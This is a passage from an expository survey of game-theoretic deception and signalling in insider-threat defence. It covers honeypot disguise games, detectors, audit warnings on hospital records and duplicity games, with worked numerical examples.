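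If the defender and the insider share some interests, her signals can inform him even when she can lie without penalty. Suppose that 20 of the 70 real servers hold payroll data and that the defender wants the insider to use the other 50 for his work, though he would still enter any real server. If she flags the honeypots and the payroll servers, 30 of the 50 flagged nodes are honeypots, so his posterior that a flagged node is a honeypot is 0.6, and he stays out. She has no reason to flag ordinary servers as well, because that would keep him from his work. The flags therefore protect every payroll server without requiring her to commit to a rule. The scheme fails if there are more payroll servers than honeypots. With 40 payroll servers, the posterior after a flag would be 30/70, or about 0.43, and he would enter the flagged nodes too.

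### The honeypot disguise game

The defender in the flag example wanted the insider out of everything, but a defender who hopes to catch an intruder wants him out of the real systems and inside the honeypots. Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, modelled this defender as the sender in a signalling game, and several later papers build on theirs. She can disguise a honeypot as a real system to attract him, or a real system as a honeypot to deter him. The receiver is an attacker with the payoffs of a malicious insider. He can attack a system, withdraw from it, or test it first and use the result to choose between the two.

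Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, leave out the test and use the following illustrative payoffs.

| System | If he attacks | If he withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Defender −10, attacker 15 | Defender 1, attacker 0 |
| Honeypot | Defender 5, attacker −22 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

If the attacker believes with probability p that a system is a honeypot, his expected payoff from attacking it is 15(1 − p) − 22p, or 15 − 37p. His belief threshold is therefore 15/37, or about 0.405, above which he expects to lose by attacking.

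Pawlick and Zhu show that the game has no separating equilibrium. If the defender labelled every system truthfully, the attacker would attack those labelled real and avoid those labelled honeypots. She would then want to swap all the labels, so that he would avoid her real systems and attack her honeypots. But if she always swapped them, he would take each label to mean its opposite, and she would want to swap them back.

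Only pooling remains, and the attacker decides on the prior alone. He attacks every system when fewer than 40.5 per cent are honeypots, and none when the share is higher. This holds whether the defender calls every system real or every system a honeypot.

The defender's payoff depends heavily on the number of honeypots, however. With 40 honeypots among 100 systems, the attacker attacks every system and the defender's payoff is 40 × 5 − 60 × 10 = −400. With 41, he withdraws from every system and her payoff is 59. Further honeypots would only replace real systems that would have survived anyway, so 41 is the best number.

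The result is also fragile. Pawlick and Zhu warn that near the threshold a spiteful attacker can do great damage while losing little himself. With 41 honeypots, an insider with a grudge who attacked all 100 systems would expect to lose 17, while the defender's payoff would fall from 59 to −385. A defender who faces such people would presumably want a wider margin.

With the same payoffs, the defender would do better if she could commit to a labelling rule. When she can't, the attacker attacks everything, including the 30 honeypots, and her total is −550. If she could commit, she would label all 30 honeypots and 44 of the real systems as honeypots. Honeypots would then make up 30 of the 74 systems with that label, which is exactly the attacker's threshold for withdrawing. If he breaks ties in her favour, he would withdraw from those 74 and attack only the other 26, so her total would be 44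 − 260 = −216.

With small changes to the game, the defender's signals become partly informative again. Pawlick and colleagues note in their survey that Carroll and Grosu's original version also has hybrid equilibria, in which the defender has a reason to reveal part of the truth. In *Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks*, Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues (2016) add a penalty for the defender's disguises. Separating equilibria then appear for some payoffs, as they did when false flags carried a high penalty.

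Çeker and colleagues also use an earlier estimate of processing costs during an attack to set payoffs in their model. They put the defender's cost of a compromised system at 4,000 units and the attacker's cost of attacking at 600. Those are costs of computation, but an insider who sells payroll data does a different kind of harm.

### When a detector can expose the disguise

So far the attacker has had only the label and the prior, but in practice he may also have a tool that looks for signs of disguise. Pawlick and Zhu give the example of a program that times certain processor instructions. These take longer on virtual machines, which often host honeypots. The times for real and virtual machines overlap, so any cut-off produces some errors. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu add other clues, such as traffic that all comes from one automated source or desktop icons that nobody clicks.

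A *signalling game with evidence* adds such a detector. It raises an alarm with probability β if the defender has disguised the system (the true-positive rate) and with probability α if she has not (the false-positive rate). Write e for the evidence, either an alarm or none, and λ(e | ω, m) for its probability when the state is ω and the label is m. The attacker updates on the label and then on the evidence, which together give

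μ(ω | m, e) = λ(e | ω, m) π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ λ(e | ω′, m) π(m | ω′) μ₀(ω′), summing over all states ω′.

If α equals β, the evidence is uninformative and the game reduces to cheap talk. If β is 1 and α is 0, the attacker always knows the state.

Pawlick and Zhu use a mediocre detector, with β = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Suppose 35 of 100 systems are honeypots and the defender presents all 100 as real. On average, the detector raises an alarm at 28 of the honeypots and 32.5 of the real systems. After an alarm, the attacker's posterior for a honeypot is 28/60.5, or about 0.46, so he withdraws. If there is no alarm, the posterior is 7/39.5, or about 0.18, so he attacks.

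This pooling outcome is not an equilibrium, because the defender prefers to label some honeypots honestly. A disguised honeypot now attracts an attack only when the detector misses it, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If she labelled one honestly and the attacker trusted labels unless he saw an alarm, false alarms would lead him to attack it 50 per cent of the time.

In the partly revealing equilibrium that replaces it, both sides randomise. The attacker believes the label if there is no alarm. If there is one, he acts against the label with probability 1/(α + β), about 0.77 here. He therefore attacks real systems with probability β/(α + β), or 8/13, and honeypots with probability α/(α + β), or 5/13, however the defender labels them.

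Without the detector, the attacker would have attacked all 100 systems, giving the defender a payoff of −475. With it, he attacks 40 of the 65 real systems and about 13 of the 35 honeypots, and her payoff rises to about −308. His own rises from 205 to about 304. Both sides are better off because the detector makes him more cautious. The defender loses some chances to catch him, worth 5 each, but he also leaves 25 real systems alone, each worth 11 more to her than if he had compromised it.

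The next table gives her total payoff over 100 systems, calculated from the same payoffs, for four levels of detection.

| Honeypots | No detector | β = 0.8, α = 0.5 | β = 0.9, α = 0.3 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −625 | −625 | −513 | −750 |
| 35 | −475 | −308 | −428 | −650 |
| 45 | 55 | −231 | −343 | −550 |

With 25 honeypots, the weaker detector changes nothing, because an alarm raises the attacker's posterior only to about 0.35 and he attacks anyway. The sharper detector gives him a reason to hold back, which helps the defender. With 45 honeypots, he would attack nothing if he had no detector, so any useful detector makes him more willing to attack and hurts the defender. A perfect detector is the worst case for the defender in every row.

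Pawlick and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the attacker behaves in equilibrium. His choices depend on his own payoffs and on the detector, so a better detector does not necessarily hurt the defender. They suggest that defenders should not always try to remove every clue to a disguise, because a clue can deter attackers.

That advice applies within limits, since against the weaker detector the defender gains only when honeypots make up between about 30 and 40 per cent of the network, which matches the range Pawlick and Zhu found numerically. A defender who is free to add honeypots would do better to deter the attacker altogether. Detection raises the number she needs for this from 41 to 53, or to 68 against the sharper detector.

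The detector's balance of errors also affects how honest the defender is. Two detectors can have the same gap of 0.6 between their true-positive and false-positive rates but create different incentives. A detector with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 misses a disguise 10 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on an honest label 30 per cent of the time, so honesty misleads the attacker more often than lying does. A detector with rates of 0.7 and 0.1 misses a disguise 30 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on an honest label only 10 per cent of the time, so lying misleads him more often.

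Pawlick and colleagues prove that the defender adapts her labelling to the attacker's detector. If both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the attacker and neither state is too common, their formulas imply that three-quarters of her labels are true against the 0.9 detector and one-quarter against the 0.7 detector. Labels that are usually false are still informative, since the attacker can assume the opposite. Their numerical results suggest that he does best with a detector whose two error rates are equal.

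All of this assumes that both sides know α and β. An insider who wrote his own fingerprinting script may have only a rough idea of its error rates, and the defender may not know that the script exists.

### Choosing the share of honeypots

Disguising real systems may be harder than these games assume, because those systems must also do their normal work. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*. Their signal is a node's "liveness", meaning how busy it looks. A real node looks busy with a fixed probability γ, so the defender chooses only how many honeypots to add and how often they look busy.

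In their numerical example, a honeypot costs the defender 5 to run, plus 80 if it is to look busy. She gains 100 from an attack on a busy honeypot and 10 from an attack on a quiet one. She loses 40 from an attack on a busy real node and 20 from an attack on a quiet real node. The attacker's payoff from each attack is the reverse of her gain or loss, less 10 for attacking. He therefore attacks a busy node if his posterior probability that it is a honeypot is below 3/14, or about 0.21, and a quiet node if that probability is below 1/3.

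Take 100 real nodes of which half look busy. The equilibrium then depends on the number of honeypots in three ranges:

- With 13 or fewer, all the honeypots look busy and the attacker attacks every node.
- With 14 to 38, about 14 honeypots look busy, just enough to make him indifferent at busy nodes, and the rest look quiet. He attacks 90 per cent of busy nodes and every quiet one.
- With 39 or more, about 14 still look busy, and there are now enough quiet honeypots to make quiet nodes a bad bet. He attacks 80 per cent of busy nodes and no quiet ones.

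At attack rates of 90 and 80 per cent, the defender is indifferent between the two ways of presenting a honeypot. For instance, when the attacker attacks every quiet node, a quiet honeypot earns her 10 before running costs. A busy honeypot that he attacks 90 per cent of the time earns her the same amount (0.9 × 100 − 80).

To choose the number of honeypots, Xu and colleagues divide the defender's total payoff from all nodes by the number of real ones. Each honeypot adds 15 to the total in the lowest range and 5 in the middle one, so she should keep adding them within those ranges. Each one subtracts 5 in the top range, so there she should use as few as that range allows. The best number is therefore at one of the two boundaries. In this example, her payoff per real node is −30 with no honeypots, about −28 with 13, about −26 with 38 and about −18 with 39.

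They also report that the lower boundary becomes the better choice once real nodes look busy more than 79 per cent of the time, but their own figures contradict this. With γ at 0.85, their simulation of the lower boundary gives −33.5 per real node, while their expression for the upper boundary gives −28.7. The crossover appears to come from an error in the general formula for the lower boundary, which does not match the payoffs behind it. Recalculating from those payoffs shows that the upper boundary is better at every value of γ, for any payoffs that meet the paper's assumptions, including those in this example. The defender should therefore deploy just enough honeypots to make quiet nodes not worth attacking.

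Xu and colleagues then use fictitious play to ask whether players who start away from the equilibrium would reach it. In this learning process, each player assumes that the opponent will keep acting with the same frequencies as in the past, and chooses the best response. Chance draws a new honeypot or real node each round. They ran 100,000 rounds with γ at 0.5 and slightly more honeypots than the upper boundary requires. The attack rate settled at 80 per cent for busy nodes and zero for quiet ones, and honeypots looked busy 35 per cent of the time, as in the equilibrium. They prove that play converges to the equilibrium whenever the share of honeypots is close to a boundary but not on it, except at one value of γ.

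The defender fixes the share of honeypots in advance, and play converges to the equilibrium for that share, even if another share would have served her better, as in the simulation with γ at 0.85. The attacker must also know the share and γ from the start. Learning can be slow. With γ at 0.85 his behaviour settled after a few rounds, but with γ at 0.5 the averages took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 rounds to settle. An automated attacker that probes thousands of nodes might learn this way, but an employee who loses his job after his first honeypot will not.

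## Warnings when only some accesses can be checked

In the flag example, the number of honeypots was fixed, and the defender chose only what to say about them. An auditor chooses both what share of accesses to check, which sets the insider's prior, and when to warn him that a check may follow. Each choice affects the other because a warning deters only if audits follow often enough.

### How many false warnings an audit supports

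Suppose an auditor has time to check one suspicious access in five. An insider who wants to read a record he has no legitimate reason to see gains 1 if nobody checks the access and loses 2 if somebody does. Without a warning, he expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so he goes ahead. If he believes with probability p that an audit will follow, the access is worth 1 − 3p to him, so he expects to gain only if p is below his belief threshold of 1/3.

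The auditor now commits to warning the insider on every access she will audit and on half of the others. Out of 100 attempts, she audits 20 and warns on all 20, and she also warns on 40 of the 80 she does not audit. After a warning, the insider's posterior probability of an audit is 20/60, exactly his threshold, so he stops under the usual tie-breaking convention. The warnings stop 60 attempts. The other 40 go ahead without a warning, and he knows they will not be audited. His expected gain is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, the same as before.

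The same steps give the rate of false warnings in general. Let z be the probability of an audit, g the insider's gain from an unaudited access and l his loss from an audited one. If the auditor warns on every audited access and on a share x of the rest, he is indifferent when zl = (1 − z)xg, so

x = zl / ((1 − z)g).

Each audit supports l/g false warnings. In the example l/g is two, so each audit stops three attempts. Auditing 10 per cent of accesses would stop 30 per cent of attempts, and auditing a third would stop them all, even without warnings.

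### What the auditor gives up

All 20 audits in the example fall on attempts that the insider abandons, so the auditor never catches him. Whether the warnings still benefit her depends on her gain from auditing an improper access, c, and her loss from missing one, d. Her total payoff over 100 attempts is 20c − 80d without warnings and −40d with them. The warnings reduce her losses by 40d but remove gains of 20c, so she does better with them if c is less than 2d. The next table sets d at 1.

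| Value of a catch (c) | Payoff without warnings | Payoff with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 | −40 |
| 2 | −40 | −40 |
| 3 | −20 | −40 |

In the middle row, each side gains what the other loses, and the warnings make no difference. In the last row, she should give no warnings, so that the audits can catch him.

Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues prove the general version in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015). When the insider would go ahead without a warning, the best warnings help the defender if and only if c/d is less than l/g. This is likely when a missed attack harms the defender more than it benefits the insider, or when punishment harms the insider more than it benefits the defender.

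They also find a case in which the auditor uses warnings to encourage an attempt rather than deter one. The absence of a warning serves as bait, much as a honeypot does. Suppose the auditor checks half of all accesses, which is enough to keep the insider away. She would like him to try, because she gains 3 if she catches him and loses 1 if she misses him. If she warns on half of the accesses she will audit and on no others, the probability of an audit on an unwarned access is exactly 1/3. He is then willing to go ahead when he sees no warning, and she earns 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 per attempt, compared with nothing if he stays away.

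An auditor might also consider warning less often, for fear that staff will tire of the messages. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (2019), Cooney, Wang and colleagues point out that police who put up a speed-enforcement sign on days without a patrol have the same worry. The paper also proves that cutting true and false warnings in the same proportion leaves a perfectly rational attacker's gain unchanged and makes the defender worse off. With half as many warnings in the first example, 70 attempts in 100 go ahead and only 10 of those are audited. If c and d are both 1, the auditor's payoff falls from −40 to −50.

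### Choosing where to guard and what to say

Xu and colleagues developed their result for a Stackelberg security game, where the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. They add a second stage. The attacker picks a target and approaches it, receives a message about whether it is guarded, and then attacks or gives up.

In their example, nine air marshals cover 20 identical flights, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. The attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, while the defender loses 2 in the first case and gains 1 in the second. The attacker expects to gain 0.1, so he attacks, and the defender's expected payoff is −0.65. A tenth marshal would have deterred him completely, but she can nearly make up for the missing marshal with announcements. If the captain announces a marshal on all nine guarded flights and on nine of the 11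 unguarded ones, half of the 18 announcements are true, which is enough to deter an attacker who hears one. He then attacks only if he has boarded one of the other two flights, and her expected payoff rises to −0.2. On larger fleets that are also one marshal short, her expected loss shrinks towards zero with announcements but never falls below 0.5 without them.

For a single target the best rule again comes from a small linear programme. Write w₁ and w₀ for the probabilities that the target is guarded and unguarded with a warning, and s₁ and s₀ for the same probabilities without one. The defender solves:

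- maximise s₁c − s₀d
- subject to w₀g − w₁l ≤ 0 (he gives up when warned)
- and s₀g − s₁l ≥ 0 (he goes ahead when not warned)
- with w₁ + s₁ = z and w₀ + s₀ = 1 − z.

In the audit example the solution is w₁ = 0.2, w₀ = 0.4, s₁ = 0 and s₀ = 0.4. When there are several targets, the defender also chooses z for each one, limited by the number of guards she has. Xu and colleagues show that the best allocation of guards with messages can differ from the best allocation without them, and that it can be found by solving only a modest number of linear programmes.

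Their method relies on the claim that, with the best messages, guarding a target more never lowers the defender's payoff. This holds when messages serve to deter, as on the flights, but fails when the defender gains from attacks. If she gains 2 from catching an attacker and loses 1 from missing him, and he loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if missed, her payoff is 0.5 when she guards the target half the time and 0.4 when she guards it 60 per cent of the time. It falls to zero when she always guards it, because he then stays away. The proof overlooks the condition that the attacker must still want to attack when he is not warned.

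The gain also depends on when the message arrives. A passenger who hears the announcement can go ahead or give up, but he cannot change planes. In *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) study an attacker who hears the message before he picks a target, and find that telling him only about the guards does not help the defender. The defender could use any guard pattern the attacker might infer from a message every time, without sending a message, so no mixture of messages beats the best single pattern.

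Disclosure helps in their model when the defender has a second secret. Their example has two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Each day two rhinos graze on separate pastures, either both in the lowlands or both in the mountains, with the lowlands slightly more likely, say 55 per cent. A ranger knows from radio tags where they are and can guard one pasture. A poacher gains 2 from an unguarded pasture with a rhino, loses 1 if the ranger is there, and loses 0.5 on a wasted trip. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher kills a rhino.

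Her best plan without messages is to guard one of the two occupied pastures at random. The poacher then goes to the lowlands for an expected gain of 0.05, and she expects to lose 2.75. If she instead gives interviews under a known rule, she can make the same statement on every mountain day and on nine out of every 11 lowland days. After that statement the two kinds of day are equally likely, so the poacher's expected gain from a trip is zero and he stays at home. On the remaining 10 per cent of days he learns that the rhinos are in the lowlands and goes there, and she expects to lose 5. Her overall expected loss falls to 0.5, while his expected gain is still 0.05.

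Rabinovich and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two losses has no upper limit, and that a linear programme finds the guard allocation and the messages together in polynomial time. In about 2,500 randomly generated games, disclosure helped more when there were more hidden states and when the two sides' interests were less opposed. They suggest that the improvement would exceed 40 per cent in at least half of all such games, but that figure depends on the arbitrary 0.5 they added to every payoff so that they could take ratios.

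Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, apply the same idea to parking enforcement. They ask how an authority should divide enforcement between locations when it can also send messages about it. In their model, drivers care only about how much enforcement they expect. A company that divides a few auditors between departments has a similar problem.

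### Attackers of unknown type

These defenders know what the attacker wants. A 2016 follow-up by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, drops that assumption and lets the defender send a different message to each type of attacker. If every type receives the same message before acting, the defender gains nothing from sending it, for the same reason as with the poacher and the guards.

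In the paper's example, a firm with one research team faces a rival start-up, which works on product 1 with probability 0.55 and on product 2 otherwise. A start-up on product 1 leaves the market if it believes the team is on product 1 with probability at least 2/3. A start-up on product 2 leaves if it believes the team is on product 2 with probability at least 1/2. The firm cannot meet both conditions, so without messages it drives out only start-ups on product 1, 55 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the firm assigns the team by a coin toss and then learns which product the start-up is working on. If it is product 2, the firm says nothing and the start-up leaves. If it is product 1, the firm tells the start-up to leave whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when it is not. Three-quarters of start-ups on product 1 then leave, and the overall rate rises to about 86 per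 cent.

If the firm has to ask the start-up for its type, the second type would lie to get the more informative message. A rule that makes honesty worthwhile drives out about 78 per cent. The paper's figures are 87.5 and 77.3 per cent, apparently because it weights the two types equally at the last step. In *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022), the follower also reports his type before receiving his signal. An employee with a buyer for payroll data is very unlikely to report this, but a defender can still vary her warnings by something she observes, such as his department or location.

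Messages also make it easier to compute the best commitment against several types in general games. The problem is NP-hard without messages, but a linear programme solves it in polynomial time when they are allowed. This advantage disappears in security games with many targets, where the problem is NP-hard even if each type cares about at most four of them. Xu and colleagues give a fast method for one useful exception, in which each type can only attack one particular target or stay away, such as a fare dodger deciding whether to buy a ticket at his local station.

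### Warnings on hospital records

The most developed application to insiders concerns hospital staff who open patients' records. Hospitals give staff broad access because waiting for permission would delay care, and some employees use it to look up colleagues, relatives or celebrities. Software raises an alert when an access looks suspicious, and auditors review some of the alerts later. Most alerts are false, and there are far more than auditors can check.

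Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, propose that when an access triggers an alert, the user immediately sees a warning that it may be investigated and is asked whether to proceed. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, whose data they use, introduced a similar pop-up in 2018 for patients such as public figures, which asks the user for a justification. The center's system had no rule for optimising when to warn or what to audit.

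The hospital's auditor picks her cases at the end of the day, after the warnings have appeared. Unlike the captain, who knows whether a marshal is on board when he makes the announcement, she knows no more than the user at the time of the warning about whether the access will be audited. Her warning is a promise to audit with a certain probability, which she has to keep after the user has acted on it.

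Alerts arrive one by one, and for each the auditor must set w₁, w₀, s₁ and s₀ without knowing how many more will come. Yan and colleagues estimate that number from earlier days. They also include a cost that the previous examples ignored, which is that a warning may scare off someone with a good reason to open the record. For each type of alert, let P be the probability that an ordinary user gives up when warned, E the expected number of further alerts of that type that day, and k the cost of each lost access. Supposing that the insider's best choice is an access of type t, the auditor solves:

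- maximise s₁c − s₀d for type t, minus the sum of (w₁ + w₀) × P × E × k over all types
- subject to w₀g − w₁l ≤ 0 for every type (he gives up when warned)
- with s₀g − s₁l at least as high for type t as for any other (he prefers type t)
- with w₁ + s₁ for each type equal to the audit probability that its share of the budget pays for
- and with the shares adding up to no more than the remaining budget.

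She solves one such programme for each type and keeps the solution best for her. She then draws the message at random and deducts the expected cost of the audit from her budget. With the figures from the first example, a warned alert would use a third of an audit and an unwarned alert would use none.

An insider could try to exploit the estimates by waiting until late in the evening, when past data suggest that no more alerts will come and the budget is nearly spent. To prevent this, the method stops lowering its estimate of remaining alerts once it drops below a set level, which slows spending and keeps some audits in reserve.

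Yan and colleagues prove five results about the best rule:

- It warns only on the type of alert that the insider would choose.
- It audits each type with the same probability as the best rule without warnings, so his expected gain is unchanged.
- It is never worse for the auditor than the best rule without warnings.
- Under a condition on the payoffs, it audits accesses of the insider's chosen type only if they brought a warning.
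- If lost accesses cost too much, it gives no warnings at all.

The last two results extend the test for when warnings are worthwhile. Let K = P × E × k, the harm from lost accesses if every further alert of that type triggered a warning. The test becomes (c + K)/(d − K) < l/g. Yan and colleagues prove that warnings stop when K exceeds d, but their formulas imply that warnings stop earlier, once the left side passes l/g. Because E falls during the day, under the model silence can be better in the morning and warnings better in the afternoon.

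### The logs and the results

The data are access logs from 56 consecutive working days in 2017, with about 10.75 million distinct combinations of date, employee and patient. Four rules flagged an access if the employee and the patient shared a surname, a department or an address, or lived within half a mile of each other. Counting each combination of rules separately gives seven types of alert and about 460 alerts a day. The payoffs are assumptions, with magnitudes based on an expert's advice. The last column of the table, calculated from these payoffs, shows how many audits a day would deter the insider from accesses of each type without any warnings.

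| Alert | Alerts a day | Insider's gain / loss | Auditor's gain / loss | Audits to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same surname | 197 | 400 / 2,000 | 100 / 400 | 33 |
| Same department | 29 | 400 / 2,250 | 150 / 500 | 4 |
| Neighbour | 140 | 450 / 2,500 | 150 / 600 | 21 |
| Same address | 11 | 600 / 2,500 | 300 / 800 | 2 |
| Surname, neighbour | 25 | 650 / 3,000 | 400 / 1,000 | 5 |
| Surname, address | 15 | 700 / 5,000 | 600 / 1,500 | 2 |
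| Surname, address, neighbour | 43 | 800 / 6,000 | 700 / 2,000 | 5 |

On these figures, an auditor who can make 50 audits a day would audit about 11 per cent of same-surname alerts. Each audit allows five false warnings, so the auditor can warn on roughly 65 per cent of these alerts.

Yan and colleagues tested the rule on 15 days, each time using the previous 41 days to predict the alerts. They compared it with two rules that give no warnings. One sets the audit probabilities at the end of the day, and the other updates them after each alert. The two rules without warnings performed almost identically, so the new rule's advantage comes from its warnings rather than from updating.

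The next table gives the auditor's expected payoff at an alert, calculated from the reported gains and averaged over the test days. In the main case, each lost access reduces her payoff by 1, and she reserves 1 per cent of her budget to investigate people who try again after a warning. In the costly case, each lost access reduces her payoff by 10, and she reserves 5 per cent of her budget.

| Audits a day | Without warnings | With warnings | Improvement | Improvement, costly case |
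|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −381 | −320 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | −351 | −185 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | −327 | −74 | 77% | 62% |

Warnings help most when audits are plentiful. The column of audits needed to deter adds up to 72, so an auditor with 70 is like the airline that lacks one marshal. The insider still goes ahead for a tiny expected gain, and a few false warnings stop him almost every time. A hospital that could afford 70 audits a day might do just as well by paying for three more instead of using warnings.

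The rule is quick enough to use. On a laptop it took 0.06 seconds per alert, which a user would not notice.

### Real logs with assumed payoffs

The logs are good evidence about the workload because they record how many alerts arrive and when. The test shows that the budget lasts the day and that predictions from past weeks are adequate. The logs also supply P, which is based on the study's only observation of real people responding to a warning. Over three months, 18.6 per cent of users who received the hospital's existing warnings gave up, and Yan and colleagues assume that ordinary users would give up at the same rate under the new rule.

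Nobody received the optimised warnings, since the insider exists only in the linear programme. The expected payoffs assume that he knows the warning rule, calculates correctly and gives up whenever he is indifferent between attacking and stopping. People may well not do this. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (2020), Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues ran a laboratory game based on the rule from the air-marshal paper, and participants attacked in almost 80 per cent of trials when the theory predicted 33 per cent.

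The direction of the result was also nearly certain in advance. Leaving aside lost accesses and the small reserve, the theorems guarantee that warnings cannot hurt. The chosen payoffs make the gain large, because l/g is at least 11 times c/d for every type. The simulation adds an estimate of how much the lost accesses and the reserve reduce that gain. They nearly cancel it with 30 audits a day and leave most of it with 70.

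Even that estimate depends on how often insiders misuse records. The programme compares the harm from lost accesses with the harm from one attack that is certain to happen that day. If there were one attack every 100 working days, the expected loss from a missed same-surname access would be 4 a day instead of 400. At the start of a day, K for that type is about 0.186 × 197 × 1, or 37, so by the study's criterion the hospital should give no warnings. Yan and colleagues describe attacks as extremely rare in practice and acknowledge that there is no perfect measure of the harm from a lost access. If a nurse gives up on a record she needed, the harm could easily be more than 1/400 of the harm from a missed attack.

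An insider could also back out at every warning and try again. In the first example, 40 per cent of attempts bring no warning and are completely safe, so he would succeed after two or three tries on average. He would gain 1 instead of 0.4, and the auditor would be worse off than if she had never warned anyone. Yan and colleagues reply that backing out gives him away, and that the auditor can use her reserve to investigate repeated requests. But if 18.6 per cent of innocent users also back out, 100 warnings a day produce about 19 innocent people who look just like him. The defence therefore depends on spotting the second request, which is harder if he waits a week or asks for a different record.

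The timing of messages also matters when someone can try twice. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) models a sender who wants to dissuade a person from a risky action. The person can take the action in either of two periods and learns from the first. If the sender can observe, even imperfectly, what the person did in the first period, her best policy involves disclosing information in the second.

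### Keeping the promise to audit

Under the hospital rule, the auditor checks accesses of the insider's chosen type only if they triggered a warning, and the model predicts that no guilty insider proceeds after a warning. She never audits the unwarned accesses of that type, which are the ones he completes. When the day ends, an auditor who was free to choose would move her audits to those unwarned accesses, and insiders who expected this would stop believing the warnings. Another problem is that if the rule works perfectly, her audits find only innocent staff, and a manager who judged the programme by the number of offenders caught would probably cut its budget.

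Alternatively, the auditor can use a small amount of resources to find out where to audit. In *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (2026), Liu and Shen add a preliminary check that turns up a clue more often when something is wrong. In the version they solve, the auditor always audits where she finds a clue. In simulations with random payoffs, the preliminary checks saved more resources than they used at every accuracy level tested. Because these audits follow evidence, some should catch offenders, so the auditor has less reason to abandon her plan.

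Insiders must also keep believing in the audit rate, and *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes how that belief can collapse. Firms in its model do not know whether an inspector is stuck at a low audit rate or can raise it by working harder. Each missed audit makes it seem more likely that the inspector is stuck. After enough missed audits, every strategic firm breaks the rules, even though every inspector who can work harder is already doing so. A run of completed audits can restore the belief.

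An employee under the hospital rule could reach the same conclusion from his own experience. If he makes only the type of access that brings warnings, stops at every warning and goes ahead otherwise, the auditor never audits him, even if she always follows her rule. He has to learn the audit rate from some other source.

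## One message for insiders with different motives

The hospital's auditor designs her warnings for one insider whose payoffs she thinks she knows. A defender who gives honeypots and real servers features that hint at which is which has a harder task. Everyone who probes a node sees the same features, whether he wants to finish his work early or sell payroll data, and the defender cannot tell which kind of insider he is. She therefore needs one message rule for all of them, a problem Huang and Zhu call a *duplicity game*.

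### The duplicity game

The defender has three tools:

- The *generator* is the message rule. It sets how often honeypots and real servers show each pattern of open ports, response times and error messages.
- The *modulator* is a charge c(a) on each action a, such as a slower login for anyone who enters a node. It lowers the insider's payoff by c(a) and raises the defender's by γc(a), where γ is zero or more. Staying out carries no charge.
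- The *manipulator* sets the share of honeypots and what insiders believe that share to be. It is overt if they know the true share, though the defender can also misreport it.

She fixes all three in advance, knowing only how common each type of insider is. An insider then sees a node's pattern, updates his belief about the node and acts according to his type. If there is only one type and she uses only the generator, the game is ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

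In Huang and Zhu's case study, an insider either enters a node or stays out. Self-interested insiders make up 32 per cent of the population and malicious ones 68 per cent. Staying out is worth 0 to everyone, and entering has the following payoffs.

| Node | Self-interested insider enters | Malicious insider enters |
|---|---|---|
| Real server | Defender 1, insider 1 | Defender −0.9, insider 0.9 |
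| Honeypot | Defender −0.3, insider −0.3 | Defender 1, insider −1 |

A malicious insider who enters a honeypot gives the defender useful intelligence and loses his chance to steal data. When a self-interested insider enters one, the defender has to investigate, and he gets a penalty and extra training.

The self-interested insider has the same payoffs as the defender, and the malicious insider has the exact opposite. The first assumption is generous, because Huang and Zhu describe self-interested insiders as people who break security rules to save time, yet in the table their access to a real server is as good for the company as it is for them.

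If p is the probability that a node is a honeypot, entering is worth 1 − 1.3p to a self-interested insider and 0.9 − 1.9p to a malicious one. These values reach zero at their belief thresholds, which are about 0.769 for the self-interested insider and 0.474 for the malicious one.

### Which combinations of actions are possible

A message that several types will see has to carry a list of actions, one for each type, and each type must want to take the action meant for him. Write s for such a message and s_θ for the action it recommends to type θ. For every message s, every type θ and every alternative action b, the obedience constraint is

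Σ μ₀(ω) π(s | ω) [u(s_θ, θ, ω) − u(b, θ, ω)] ≥ 0, summing over the states.

If the message "enter if you are self-interested, stay out if you are malicious" appears on h honeypots and r real servers, self-interested insiders obey it when r − 0.3h ≥ 0, and malicious insiders obey it when h − 0.9r ≥ 0. Both conditions hold when the nodes with this message include between 0.9 and 3.3 honeypots for every real server.

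The reverse message would attract malicious insiders and deter self-interested ones. Deterring the self-interested requires at least 3.3 honeypots for every real server, but attracting the malicious requires at most 0.9, so no node can carry this message. This is a problem for anyone who runs honeypots, because an ideal honeypot would catch only malicious insiders.

With K actions and M types there are K^M possible lists of actions, or four in the case study. Huang and Zhu show that a defender can induce only a few of them, because all types see the same message and hold the same posterior. With two states, the posterior is a single number between 0 and 1. Each action is best for a given type on at most one unbroken stretch of that range, so he changes his action at most K − 1 times. Together the M types have at most M(K − 1) thresholds, which divide the range into at most M(K − 1) + 1 intervals,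 and each interval corresponds to one list. Ten types who can either enter or stay out have 1,024 lists between them, of which at most 11 are possible. (Huang and Zhu's own bound is looser when there are more than two actions, because it allows each type a threshold for every pair of actions.)

More lists become possible when there are more states. With three states, the posterior is a point in a triangle, and each type is indifferent between entering and staying out along a line across that triangle. Ten types give ten lines, which divide the triangle into at most 56 regions. Huang and Zhu find that, for any fixed number of states, the number of possible lists grows only polynomially with K and M.

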